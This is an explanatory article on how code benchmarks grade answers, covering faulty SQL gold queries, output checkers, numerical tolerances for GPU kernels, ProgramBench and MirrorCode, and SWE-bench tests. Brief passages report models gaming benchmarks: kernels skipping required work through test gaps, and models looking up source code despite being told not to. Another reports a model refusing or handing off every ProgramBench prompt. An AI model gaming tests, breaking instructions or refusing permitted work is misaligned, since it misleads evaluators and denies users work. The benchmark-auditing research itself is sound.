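Database queries are a harder case. In text-to-SQL tasks, a model turns an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. The grader runs this query and a human-written gold query on the same database, and passes the model's query if the results match. Execution accuracy is the share of questions passed. Earlier graders compared the text of the two queries, so they failed many correct ones. BIRD, one of the main benchmarks, compares results as sets of rows, so it ignores row order and duplicate rows.

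When differential testing is applied to SQL queries, the database is the input, and there is usually only one, so different queries can easily return the same result by coincidence. If no row has an `id` of 2, then `WHERE id > 1` and `WHERE id > 2` select the same rows. One question in BIRD asks for a number of male patients. The gold query counts examinations and one generated query counts distinct patients, but both return 2 because no patient in the database has two matching examinations.

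*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searches for a database on which a generated query and its reference query return different results. It encodes both queries as logical constraints, uses a solver to find such a database with at most five rows per table, and then runs both queries on it to confirm the difference. When ten systems were regraded this way on BIRD, their execution accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The leading system dropped from 71.3 to 58.8 percent and from first place to third.

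On 36 questions, all ten systems passed on BIRD's database but differed from the gold query on a constructed one. Most of these mismatches don't show that the systems were worse than they had seemed, because the researchers inspected them by hand and found 31 faulty gold queries, three ambiguous questions and two real errors by the systems. One gold query was meant to exclude two codes for normal test results, but it used the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the second string on its own as false, so the query excludes only the first code.

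Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, had two SQL experts judge answers to questions from another benchmark, Spider-Realistic, without seeing the graders' verdicts. The stricter of the two graders required an answer to match the gold query's results on several databases. This removed most coincidental matches. Of 688 pairs of gold queries for different questions that returned identical results on the original database, only 0.44 percent still matched on every database. Yet for both models tested, the experts thought that only about 37 percent of the answers this grader rejected were wrong, and that 15 to 18 percent of those it accepted were also wrong. Extra databases make the grader better at detecting differences from the gold query, which helps only to the extent that the gold query is right.

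### How often gold queries are wrong

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports the largest error rates. A language-model agent tested each gold query against its database and wrote a report, and experts then reviewed every example the agent had flagged. On BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, 83 percent of the flags were right. Annotators had swapped longitude and latitude in one example from Spider 2.0-Snow, and in one from BIRD they had taken "K-12", which includes kindergarten, to mean grades 1 to 12.

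Other audits report lower rates, partly because they count different things. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. One has corrections to the queries, questions and background notes, and the other has corrections only to the queries. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections across the whole development set, most often to the query alone. In *SALUS* (2026), Zhou, Colaco and colleagues checked a random sample of that set by hand.

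| Audit | Examples | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 498 from BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% (question, notes or query) |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow | 62.8% (question, notes or query) |
| *Human-Level Text-to-SQL* | BIRD Mini-Dev | 26.5% of queries, or 16.1% with the questions left unchanged |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | 412 of 1,534, about 27% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 from the BIRD development set | 34% |
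| Liu, Qiao and colleagues | 508 from Spider-Realistic | 17.5% of queries (estimate) |

BIRD's maintainers released a revised development set in November 2025, but Zhou and colleagues found that it still contained 47 of the 68 errors in their sample. The Spider 2.0 team also updated its gold queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had taken their copy.

Even the lowest of these rates is much larger than the gaps between leading systems. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and reran 16 systems on them. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent, and from seventh place to a tie for first. GSR fell from fourth to thirteenth. With 100 questions the exact order is uncertain, but systems moved five places on average. In six cases they also added rows to the database so that wrong queries could no longer match by coincidence.

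Several gold queries left out the keyword `DISTINCT` and so counted the same item more than once. CHESS included it and lost credit. A weaker system, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake as the annotators on two of these questions, and the original grader marked it correct.

### Finding reference errors from disagreements

Graders can find a faulty reference by comparing its outputs with those of other solutions and using the task statement to settle each difference.

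1. **Run the reference on its own tests.** *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) had to exclude two problems, HumanEval/32 and Mbpp/590, because their reference solutions failed. Then run a program that is known to be wrong. Farrag found that the code released with an earlier study defined its MBPP assertions but never called them, so 252 buggy programs had passed.
2. **Collect several solutions written from the task statement alone.** They can come from people or from models by different developers, as long as none of them has seen the reference.
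3. **Start where the solutions agree with each other and not with the reference.** Zhou and colleagues calculate that if four models are each right 65 percent of the time and err independently, all four will be wrong on about 1.5 percent of tasks (0.35⁴). Real models share some mistakes, so agreement among them is a reason to look at the task and doesn't settle it.
4. **Find a small input that shows the difference.** It is far easier to see which query is wrong on a table of two rows than on a table of thousands.
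5. **Ask someone to judge the outputs without knowing which came from the reference.** The judge needs more options than "reference" and "candidate", since both outputs may be acceptable, the statement may not settle the question, or the input may break the precondition.
6. **Correct the fault and regrade every candidate.** A wrong reference needs new expected outputs for all its inputs. If both outputs are acceptable, the grader has to accept both. For SQL, *NL2SQLBench* (2026) suggests comparing against several valid queries.

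Simple voting works quite well for the third step. On 298 BIRD questions with hand-checked labels, Zhou and colleagues flagged a gold query when most of four models disagreed with it. This scored 0.89 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their full system, which learns which model to trust for each kind of query, scored 0.92. Some flags will be wrong with either method, so a person still has to make the final decision.

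The builder should also check a random sample of tasks on which every solution agreed with the reference. Reviewing only the failures can only turn fails into passes, so every correction raises the scores. When Jin and Zhu corrected their whole sample, an average of 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right, and 8.0 changed from right to wrong.

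## Accepting every valid answer: checkers and tolerances

The easiest way to accept more than one valid output is to put the program's output and the expected output into a standard form before comparing them. Programming contests have long done this with ready-made comparators. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several that cover most contest problems. One splits the output into tokens and ignores spaces and line breaks between them. Another ignores capitalization in YES and NO answers. Three compare decimal numbers and allow an absolute or relative error of up to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹.

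If the task accepts a list in any order, the grader can sort the expected and actual lists before comparing them. But it should ignore only differences that the task statement allows. In the HumanEval task that asks for common elements in sorted order, sorting both outputs would hide the mistake in ChatGPT's function.

This does not help with `[A, B, D]` and `[A, C, D]`, which are different paths, not two ways of writing the same path. A grader could store both, but some tasks have too many valid answers to list. A topological sort orders the nodes of a graph so that every link points forward. Wang and colleagues note that a graph with *n* nodes can have up to *n*! such orders, which for 20 nodes is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

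### A checker for shortest paths

A checker tests the property that makes an answer valid. For the shortest-path task it could look like this:

```python
def check(graph, start, end, path, best):
    if not isinstance(path, list) or not path:
        return False
    if path[0] != start or path[-1] != end:
        return False
    length = 0
    for a, b in zip(path, path[1:]):
        if b not in graph[a]:      # no such link
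            return False
        length += 1                # or add the link's weight
    if length < best:
        raise ValueError("the reference path is not the shortest")
    return length == best
```

Here `graph[a]` is the set of nodes that `a` links to, and `best` is the number of links in a shortest path. From A to D, the checker accepts both two-link paths and rejects `[A, D]`, which uses a link that doesn't exist.

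Every check before the last comparison follows from the task statement. The last comparison uses `best`, which usually comes from the length of the reference's path. Ties between equally short paths no longer matter, but a bug in the reference can still make the checker reject a correct answer. For A to A, the faulty reference returns an empty list. If the builder computes `best` as the number of nodes minus one, it is −1, and the correct answer `[A]` fails. Running the checker on the reference's own output would reveal this bug, because an empty path is invalid.

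A reference path that is valid but too long is harder to notice. If a candidate finds a shorter one, the reference is wrong, so the checker raises an error. If no candidate does, the checker will accept paths that are too long. On small graphs, the builder can avoid this by computing `best` from a list of all the paths.

Some checkers need no reference at all. To check a topological sort, a program needs only the input graph and the candidate's output.

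### What contests do, and what the datasets left out

Contest organisers call a custom checker a special judge. It typically reads the input, the contestant's output and a reference output. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses plain token comparison for 33 of its 39 olympiad problems and custom checkers for the other six. One of the six has the same two parts as the shortest-path checker. It verifies the optimum that the candidate reports, then the arrangement that is supposed to achieve it.

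Wang and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, accept several answers. *CodeElo* (2025) found that 30 of 100 randomly sampled Codeforces problems need a special judge. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out the problems that exact comparison can't grade fairly from a broader collection of 34,757 Python problems. The model picked 14.57 percent, about four fifths of them because they accept multiple answers and the rest because of numerical tolerance. On those problems, exact comparison rejected 59 percent of the correct solutions.

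Contest sites publish their problems but usually not their tests. CodeContests, a widely used 2022 dataset of 13,610 problems, therefore included tests made by mutating existing inputs, and it had no custom checkers. Wang and colleagues examined 10,166 of its problems and found more than 4,000 on which the tests rejected at least 90 percent of correct programs. The two causes were the missing checkers and invalid input. Only 67.1 percent of the generated tests met the constraints in the problem statement. For example, a mutated graph might contain a cycle and so have no topological sort.

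CodeContests+ replaced the tests for 11,690 of the problems. For each problem:

1. A language model writes a generator, which is a program that produces inputs, and about 20 commands that run it with different sizes and special cases.
2. A second program, the validator, checks each input against the stated constraints. The model revises the generator until every input passes.
3. An accepted solution runs on the inputs to supply reference outputs.
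4. A model decides if the problem has several valid answers. It then selects a ready-made comparator or writes a checker.

The last step has a weak safeguard. The system runs each checker on the example in the problem statement, using the example's output as both the candidate's answer and the reference's. A checker that accepts only the reference's answer will pass this test, and Wang and colleagues report that rejecting correct answers was the more common fault.

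The CodeContests+ paper evaluated its tests on 1.72 million human submissions with known verdicts. For a given standard of accuracy on both correct and incorrect programs, the largest version of CodeContests+ had almost twice as many usable problems as CodeContests.

### How accurate the new tests are

Three later projects tried to improve on CodeContests+. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a model write three checkers for each problem and keeps the one that does best on 40 trial cases. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs the tests on programs known to be right or wrong, and shows the model each wrong verdict so it can revise the generator and the checker. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has a model study individual programs and write inputs to break them.

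Each cell below gives the share of correct programs rejected, followed by the share of wrong programs accepted.

| Tests | Zhou, Zheng and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Shi, Yin and colleagues, problems with special judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 46.3% / 7.7% | 14.8% / 18.5% | 15.3% / 22.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 31.6% / 8.6% | 16.2% / 10.7% | 3.4% / 16.0% |
| The team's own | 14.1% / 3.7% | 10.6% / 9.1% | 3.6% / 4.0% |

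The first column covers 195,988 submissions, half of them correct. Overall, the share of correct verdicts rose from 72.9 percent with CodeContests to 79.9 percent with CodeContests+ and 91.1 percent with AutoCode. The second column covers about 11 million programs. Cai and colleagues used the same pool of programs to refine their tests, which may have improved their figures slightly, though their tests already scored 14.0 and 10.6 percent before refinement.

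The columns aren't comparable because the teams prepared the data differently. Shi, Yin and colleagues removed invalid inputs and used their own improved checkers for every dataset. Without the invalid inputs, the original CodeContests tests rejected only 1.0 percent of correct programs on 1,000 ordinary problems. This suggests that invalid inputs caused a large part of the false rejections in the first column.

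Starting from CodeContests+, improving the checkers had a smaller effect than improving the tests. On the 1,000 problems with special judges, better checkers raised the share of correct programs accepted from 95.5 to 96.6 percent and the share of wrong programs rejected from 82.1 to 84.0 percent. Adding the targeted inputs then raised the share of wrong programs rejected to 96.1 percent.

### Testing the checker

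Zheng and colleagues compared checkers written by language models with human-written ones on 27 difficult problems. GPT-5.2's checkers accepted 96.3 percent of correct submissions but also 13.5 percent of incorrect ones. The three other models' checkers accepted between 11.5 and 15.8 percent of incorrect submissions.

Shi, Yin and colleagues look for both kinds of fault. One attack gives the checker a wrong answer that looks plausible, such as a path with the right ends and length but one missing link. The other gives it a valid answer that differs from the reference's. They keep the inputs small enough for a model to work out the right verdict step by step, and have a second model review the reasoning. People had to write or repair the tools in fewer than 5 percent of cases, mostly for hard problems. Checking an answer can itself be hard, for instance when it means deciding whether two graphs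 have the same structure.

ScaleBox saves time by trying exact comparison first and running the checker only if that fails. This is safe as long as the reference's output is right.

Another option is to drop every problem that needs a special judge, as *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) does. That removes the ambiguity, but the score then excludes a common type of programming task, and generated inputs still need a validator. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) used only tasks with exact outputs and still found many generated inputs on which accepted programs crashed or disagreed. Two reviewers examined a sample of 300 such inputs, and based on the ones both judged invalid, an estimated 94.4 percent of all such inputs were invalid.

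### Why correct programs return different numbers

Numerical tasks often have a single exact answer that programs can only approximate. Computers store most decimal numbers with a small rounding error and round again after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6.

The differences are larger in GPU kernels, the small programs that run in parallel on graphics processors and do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. A kernel that adds up a million numbers splits them among processing units and then combines the partial sums, and each kernel may split them differently. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *KernelBench-Verified* that this leads to errors of about 10⁻⁴ with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ when several such steps run in sequence.

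Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, introduced the best-known benchmark for writing kernels. Each of its 250 tasks gives the model a program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and asks for a faster version. The grader runs both on five random inputs of a fixed shape and compares the outputs. An output element *o* matches the reference value *r* if

$$|o - r| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol} \cdot |r|$$

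where *atol* is the absolute tolerance and *rtol* the relative one. KernelBench originally set both to 0.01.

### What a loose check lets through

An absolute tolerance of 0.01 is too loose when the correct values are much smaller than that. One KernelBench task applies softmax to 393,216 numbers at a time. Softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, so the average share is about 0.0000025. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Checker* that a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

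The inputs also all lay between 0 and 1, so a kernel could omit a step that replaces negative numbers with zero and still return the right output. Testing more inputs from the same range would not reveal the omission. Some generated kernels have appeared fast because gaps like this in the tests let them skip required work.

To measure the gaps, Du and colleagues made mutants of correct kernels for 188 tasks. They kept 7,384 mutants that at least one valid input could expose. KernelBench's check missed 16.9 percent of them, and the rate depended heavily on the type of fault:

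| Fault | Missed | Why the check misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as + for − | 8.7% | Random inputs expose most of these |
| Boundary, such as skipping leftover elements | 22.9% | The fixed shapes divide evenly into blocks, so there are no leftovers |
| Synchronisation between parallel threads | 27.8% | Small, regular workloads rarely trigger the fault |
| Precision, such as adding up in a 16-bit format | 78.6% | The error is smaller than the tolerance |

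### Tighter tolerances and new inputs

KernelBench later tightened its tolerance for 32-bit numbers to 10⁻⁴. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that this reduced the share of kernels accepted, out of 2,638, from 93.7 to 84.6 percent. But 1,263 of the kernels that passed the tighter check failed the paper's own, stricter verifier, so tolerance was only part of the problem.

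Zhang and colleagues thought a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ was too strict for kernels that add numbers in a different order, so they chose 10⁻³. On tasks with a single operation, tightening the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ lowered GPT-5.5's solve rate from 99 to 83 percent and Claude Opus 4.7's from 95 to 71 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 83 percent. Many of the rejected kernels were probably correct, given Zhang and colleagues' estimate of normal rounding error, though the drop alone doesn't show this.

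KernelBench-Verified also tests each kernel on the original inputs multiplied by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1. This exposed a numerical fault in a GPT-5.5 kernel that computed a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The kernel's error was below 10⁻⁴ on the original inputs but 0.236 on the inputs multiplied by 3.

Du and colleagues found that these changes together caught 8.5 percentage points more mutants than the original check, with 4.0 points from the new inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance of 10⁻³. Many boundary faults still went undetected because KernelBench-Verified kept the input shapes fixed. Zhang and colleagues did this on purpose, since writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. I think they are right about KernelBench, where the task specifies the shape and so makes it part of the precondition. If the task is to write a kernel for a general library, the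 grader should vary the shape.

More extreme inputs can make a correct kernel fail. If large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, their sum is small but the rounding errors are still large. Correct kernels failed 107 times on one set of random inputs that Du and colleagues reconstructed from an earlier paper. Choosing inputs by the mutants they caught worked much better. Two inputs per task caught 98.0 percent of the mutants, and 94.8 percent of mutants that weren't used to choose the inputs.

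### Setting the tolerance from the computation

The reference has rounding errors too. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format where the kernel's result was almost exactly right and the PyTorch reference was 24 percent off. PyTorch's default tolerances flagged 24 percent of runs of correct kernels from one library, often for this reason. A simple remedy is to run the reference with 64-bit numbers. *CANN Bench* (2026) does this and also runs a reference at the kernel's precision to discount errors that come from the number format.

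When a test fails on a correct kernel, a developer may loosen the tolerance. From the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test allowed absolute and relative errors of 0.5 and missed a fault that corrupted the output.

No single tolerance suits all inputs. For one operation, correct kernels needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on typical inputs and 0.125 on difficult ones. *MKEvolve* (2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operation, based on the errors of correct code in 20 trial runs. It checks the final result and also the intermediate ones, which can reveal faults whose effects a later operation would hide.

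Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates an error limit for each output element from the input and a description of where the kernel may round. In the main tests, it accepted all 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. On one of them, it caught 116 of 124 mutants, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances. Its usual limits assume that rounding errors average out, an assumption that can fail on regular inputs such as a block of identical values. A stricter mode uses worst-case limits instead.

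## Setting tasks that ask for a copy of an existing program

When the task is to copy an existing program, the original's output is the only right answer for each input. Two benchmarks from 2026 set this kind of task. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs, ranging from small terminal utilities to the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. *MirrorCode*, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluator METR, uses 25. In both, the solver gets the documentation and the compiled program, which it can run on any input, but not the source code. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

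### Queryable and hidden references

A reference is queryable if the solver can run it on inputs of its choice, and hidden if only the grader can run it. In the shortest-path task the reference was hidden, so a solver could not learn that it returns `None` when no path leads from A to E. With a queryable reference, the solver could have run that case. It could also have found that the reference returns an empty list for A to A, and would have had to copy that behavior. Failing a candidate for a different answer is fair when the solver could have checked the reference.

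But each run shows the output for only one input. If the program returns `[A, B, D]` for a path from A to D, it may choose the alphabetically first path, or it may follow links in the order someone entered them. To find out which, the solver has to think of ties and then test a graph on which the two rules give different paths. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), John Yang, ProgramBench's lead author, calls this a test of curiosity. A model that has not probed the program enough will fail even if it writes code well.

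In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided the work between two agents, which are language models that can run commands. The first agent probes the program and writes a specification, and the second writes the code. This raised ProgramBench test pass rates by 6.9 to 21.3 percent across four models, compared with a single agent doing both jobs. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the first agent had its own allowance of up to 1,000 turns.

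In one of their examples, a single GPT-5.5 agent was copying gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. On its fourth turn it got a full list of the program's groups of functions, but it never mentioned six of those groups again. Its copy left out all six and failed 126 tests.

### How ProgramBench gets its tests

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of ProgramBench's tests. For each program:

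1. The agent reads the source code, documentation and existing tests, and runs the program on varied inputs.
2. It turns what it observes into tests of the printed text, the files created or the exit code, a number that reports success or failure.
3. It measures which lines of the source code the tests execute, and writes more tests to reach the others.
4. A linter, which searches code for suspicious patterns, flags weak tests for the agent to revise.
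5. The system discards any test that the original doesn't pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passes.

ProgramBench has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. About a fifth came from the projects' own test suites. On a sample of 100 programs, ProgramBench's tests executed an average of 79.7 percent of the source lines, compared with 56.8 percent for the projects' own tests. This comparison slightly overstates ProgramBench's advantage, because many of the projects' tests check single functions. Twelve projects had suites that test the whole program, and those suites covered 66.1 percent of lines, compared with 62.2 percent for ProgramBench's tests.

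A test can execute a line without checking its result. For example, a test might run a program with `--help` and check only that it exits normally, so any program that doesn't crash will pass. Adding the linter and the checks against the original and a dummy reduced the average share of a program's tests that the dummy passed from 18.5 percent to 3.7 percent. The stricter tests also lowered four models' pass rates by 20 to 30 percentage points without changing their ranking.

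The linter also flags tests that accept either of two outputs, such as a line that starts with `gcc -c` or `clang -c`. Such a test is too lenient for a copying task, because the solver can find out which one the original prints. The test would be right if the task had a prose specification that allowed both.

Some of the remaining tests are lenient. In one of the paper's examples, the database program DuckDB imports a small table and selects one row. The test passes if the output contains "Bob" and not "Alice", so a copy that printed the row in the wrong format would pass. The linter has a rule against matching such short pieces of text, but a violation only prompts a revision.

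### Can the solver find everything that the tests check?

Some output depends on details that even a careful copy might not reproduce, such as the last digits of a long calculation. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 programs and found five where this could plausibly matter: a calculator, a plotting tool, the molecular simulator GROMACS and two geographic data packages. The tests for these programs mostly check command options, file formats and text, and none check such numbers. This avoids false rejections, but a copy of GROMACS could probably get the physics wrong and still pass most of its tests.

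The audit also found no tests that used undocumented options or subcommands. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It reports that the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, use two subcommands, one of them `kfreq`, that the solver's documentation doesn't mention.

Yang and colleagues argue that every tested behaviour is discoverable, because the solver can run the same command as the test. An undocumented five-letter subcommand is discoverable only in principle. Trying all 26⁵ possible names, about 11.9 million, within ProgramBench's six-hour limit would take 550 runs per second. A model that remembered seqtk from its training data could use the name without searching. Such a test rewards memory, so the builder should document the subcommand or drop the test.

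A commenter on the post was also concerned that about 10 percent of one program's tests carried a note saying that the original had failed them. The grader ignores those tests, but they show how often the agent wrote a test that was wrong or gave inconsistent results, and why the builder has to run every test on the original.

### MirrorCode's stricter match and clearer target

MirrorCode gives the solver more help but requires a closer match. Epoch AI gives the solver about two thirds of the tests and a tool for scoring its code on them at any time. The rest stay hidden, so a program that just stores the answers to the visible tests will fail.

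| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests the solver can see | None | 66% on average |
| What the tests check | Chosen features of the text, files or exit code | Exact text on standard output and standard error |
| Programming language | The solver's choice | Fixed for each task |
| Fully solved by Claude Opus 4.7 at launch | 0% | 56% |

Opus 4.7 did far better on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench, partly because Epoch AI chose programs it considered feasible to copy and allowed much more computing. Opus 4.7's attempts at ProgramBench cost $3.81 on average, while a single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

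A bigger budget alone might not have helped much on ProgramBench, though. In 98.1 percent of runs across all nine models, the model submitted its work before it ran out of time or steps. With no visible tests, it had to judge whether the copy was complete. MirrorCode's scoring tool shows the solver when work remains, which probably explains part of the difference.

### When a copy fails one test in 2,001

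Both benchmarks count a program as solved only if the copy passes every test. One of MirrorCode's programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best copies passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, a result Epoch AI calls near-perfect. They still count as failures because they failed on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing date annotations.

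All-or-nothing scoring gets harsher as the number of tests grows. Suppose that a copy has a 1 in 2,001 chance of failing each test, independently of the others. It then passes all *n* tests with probability

$$\left(\frac{2000}{2001}\right)^n$$

If a copy has a 99.95 percent chance of passing each test, independently of the others, its chance of passing them all is 89 percent for the smallest ProgramBench suite (224 tests), 68 percent for the median (770) and 0.07 percent for the largest (14,645). The true chances would be higher, because one missing feature tends to break many tests at once. But two equally good copies can still get different verdicts just because the agent wrote more tests for one of the programs. A single faulty test also makes a task impossible to solve.

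The share of tests passed is less fragile but harder to interpret. The gomplate copy failed 126 tests because of the six missing function groups, but someone who used gomplate only to insert a user name would never notice. Another copy might fail only one test because it corrupts files. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failure can reveal a fundamental flaw, and they use the share of tests passed only to compare models.

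Which model ranks higher on ProgramBench can depend on how the results are summarised. Claude Opus 4.6 passed slightly more tests on average than Opus 4.7, 52.0 percent to 51.2. But Opus 4.7 passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3.0 percent of the programs, compared with 2.5 percent for Opus 4.6, a difference of one program.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. A company that wants to replace a program without disturbing the software around it should care about every difference. A zero for gotree would badly mislead someone estimating how much engineering work a model can do. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that failed MirrorCode copies typically pass at least 90 percent of the tests, so near misses are common. A benchmark report can include the share of programs fully solved, the full distribution of test scores, and the failed tests for any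 copy that comes close.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving important tests more weight, or checking whether software that depends on the program still works with the copy. A commenter proposes a stricter rule, under which a copy passes if another model, given both programs' source code, can't find an input that makes them behave differently. That would catch faults that fixed tests miss, but it would also penalize trivial differences more heavily unless someone judged which ones mattered.

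### Scores since the launches

None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested in May 2026 fully solved a ProgramBench task. Snorkel AI reports that GPT-5.5 solved the first one, a terminal animation called cmatrix, about a week after the launch. Chen and colleagues later reported that even the strongest models, such as GPT-5.5, fully solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Claude Fable 5 a fallback rate of 100 percent on ProgramBench, meaning that the model either refused each prompt or passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Early scores listed under Fable 5's name may therefore be a poor measure of its ability.

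When MirrorCode launched, no model solved any of its largest programs. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so its scores are not comparable with the original 56 percent.

### What a passing copy may still get wrong

Requiring a copy to reproduce the original's bugs makes sense if other software relies on them, but it makes the score a poor measure of the ability to write correct programs.

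Yang and colleagues reply that people can't consistently separate meaningful behaviour from accidents of implementation. The eighth decimal place is irrelevant in many programs but could matter in calculating a satellite's path. They therefore require a copy to reproduce everything the original does consistently. Epoch AI relies more on the choice of programs, the documentation and the visible tests to make the target clear.

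Both graders look only at behaviour, so the copy's code may be hard to maintain. It may also run far more slowly than the original, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They found that among copies that passed at least 75 percent of the tests, the median copy had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. Missing features may explain some of the difference in length. Yang and colleagues deliberately left the design to the solver, but Yang told Snorkel AI that even a model that solved 80 percent of the tasks would still have room to improve if it wrote every program as a single Python file.

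A copy that passes may also differ from the original on inputs that nobody tested. If the tests are correct, the share of copies that pass is an upper limit on the share that match the original on every input. Yang and colleagues point out that more tests are easy to add. MirrorCode's hidden tests catch memorised answers to the visible ones, but both sets come from the same sources and may miss the same cases.

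The solver may also look up the original source code or remember it. In one trial, Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told the models not to look for the source. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36 percent of tasks for three of the four models, mostly for looking up source code. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, so their benchmark now blocks internet access. MirrorCode also blocks it, and grades each copy on a separate system without the original program, so that a solver can't submit a program that just runs the original.

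A model without internet access may still remember the original program's source code from training. To test for memorisation, Yang and colleagues had models write their copies in a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose for the three GPT models and barely changed for the rest. This is weak evidence either way, because a model that remembers the source may be able to translate it, and changing the language can raise or lower scores for other reasons.

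Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models copied some programs without signs of memorisation and failed to copy some with them. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, though it can't rule out that memorisation helped. Epoch AI keeps three of the 25 programs private, which makes it harder for developers to train on those tasks.

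## Reusing the tests of an accepted patch

SWE-bench and its successors grade every candidate with the tests that came with the gold patch, which the solver can neither see nor run. In contrast, ProgramBench and MirrorCode let the solver run the reference implementation.

### How a pull request becomes a task

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 tasks from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and selected those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran each pull request's tests on the project before and after applying the rest of the change, and required at least one test to go from failing to passing.

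Each remaining pull request supplies the parts of one task:

- **Input.** The solver gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the whole project as it stood before the change.
- **Gold patch.** This is the accepted change without its tests.
- **Fail-to-pass tests.** These fail before the gold patch and pass after it, so they should show whether a candidate resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests.** These pass both before and after, so they should show whether a candidate breaks something else.

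A candidate has to pass both the fail-to-pass tests and the tests of existing behaviour. The typical task has about 50 tests of existing behaviour, but about 60 percent of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, and a single line in that test can determine whether the candidate passes.

Jimenez and colleagues saw it as a strength that a model's solution could differ from the accepted one. The grader runs the code and never compares the text of two patches. But a test gets into the fail-to-pass set because the gold patch passes it, and the procedure doesn't check that other correct patches would pass too. People usually write such tests to confirm that their own fix works. Wu and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive grader may reward patches for resembling a reference that the solver has never seen.

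### A function name, two extra bugs and a space

The task pylint-4551 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its companion program pyreverse draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, and wanted the diagram to show `a : String` for an argument declared as a string. The gold patch does this with the help of a new function, which the test file imports by name:

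```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The tests import `get_annotation`, a helper that the issue never mentions. If a candidate draws the right diagram with a helper called `read_hint`, or with no helper at all, Python stops with an import error before any test in the file has run. The verdict then depends on the name another programmer chose for a function. A text-similarity score would have deducted only a few points for the different name.

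In sympy-18199, the tests check real behaviour that the task statement leaves out. The function `nthroot_mod`, from the algebra library SymPy, finds the numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The task statement describes one bug, which is that the function misses the solution 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The accepted pull request fixed this bug and two others reported separately, and it extended the function to values of *p* that aren't prime. The tests cover all three bugs, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the stated one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

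The third case is from SWE-Bench Pro. The solver has to turn table-of-contents entries into Markdown text. The prompt specifies the format down to the spacing, and OpenAI noticed that its examples don't match the tests:

```text
prompt:  " | Chapter 1 | 1"
tests:   "  | Chapter 1 | 1"
```

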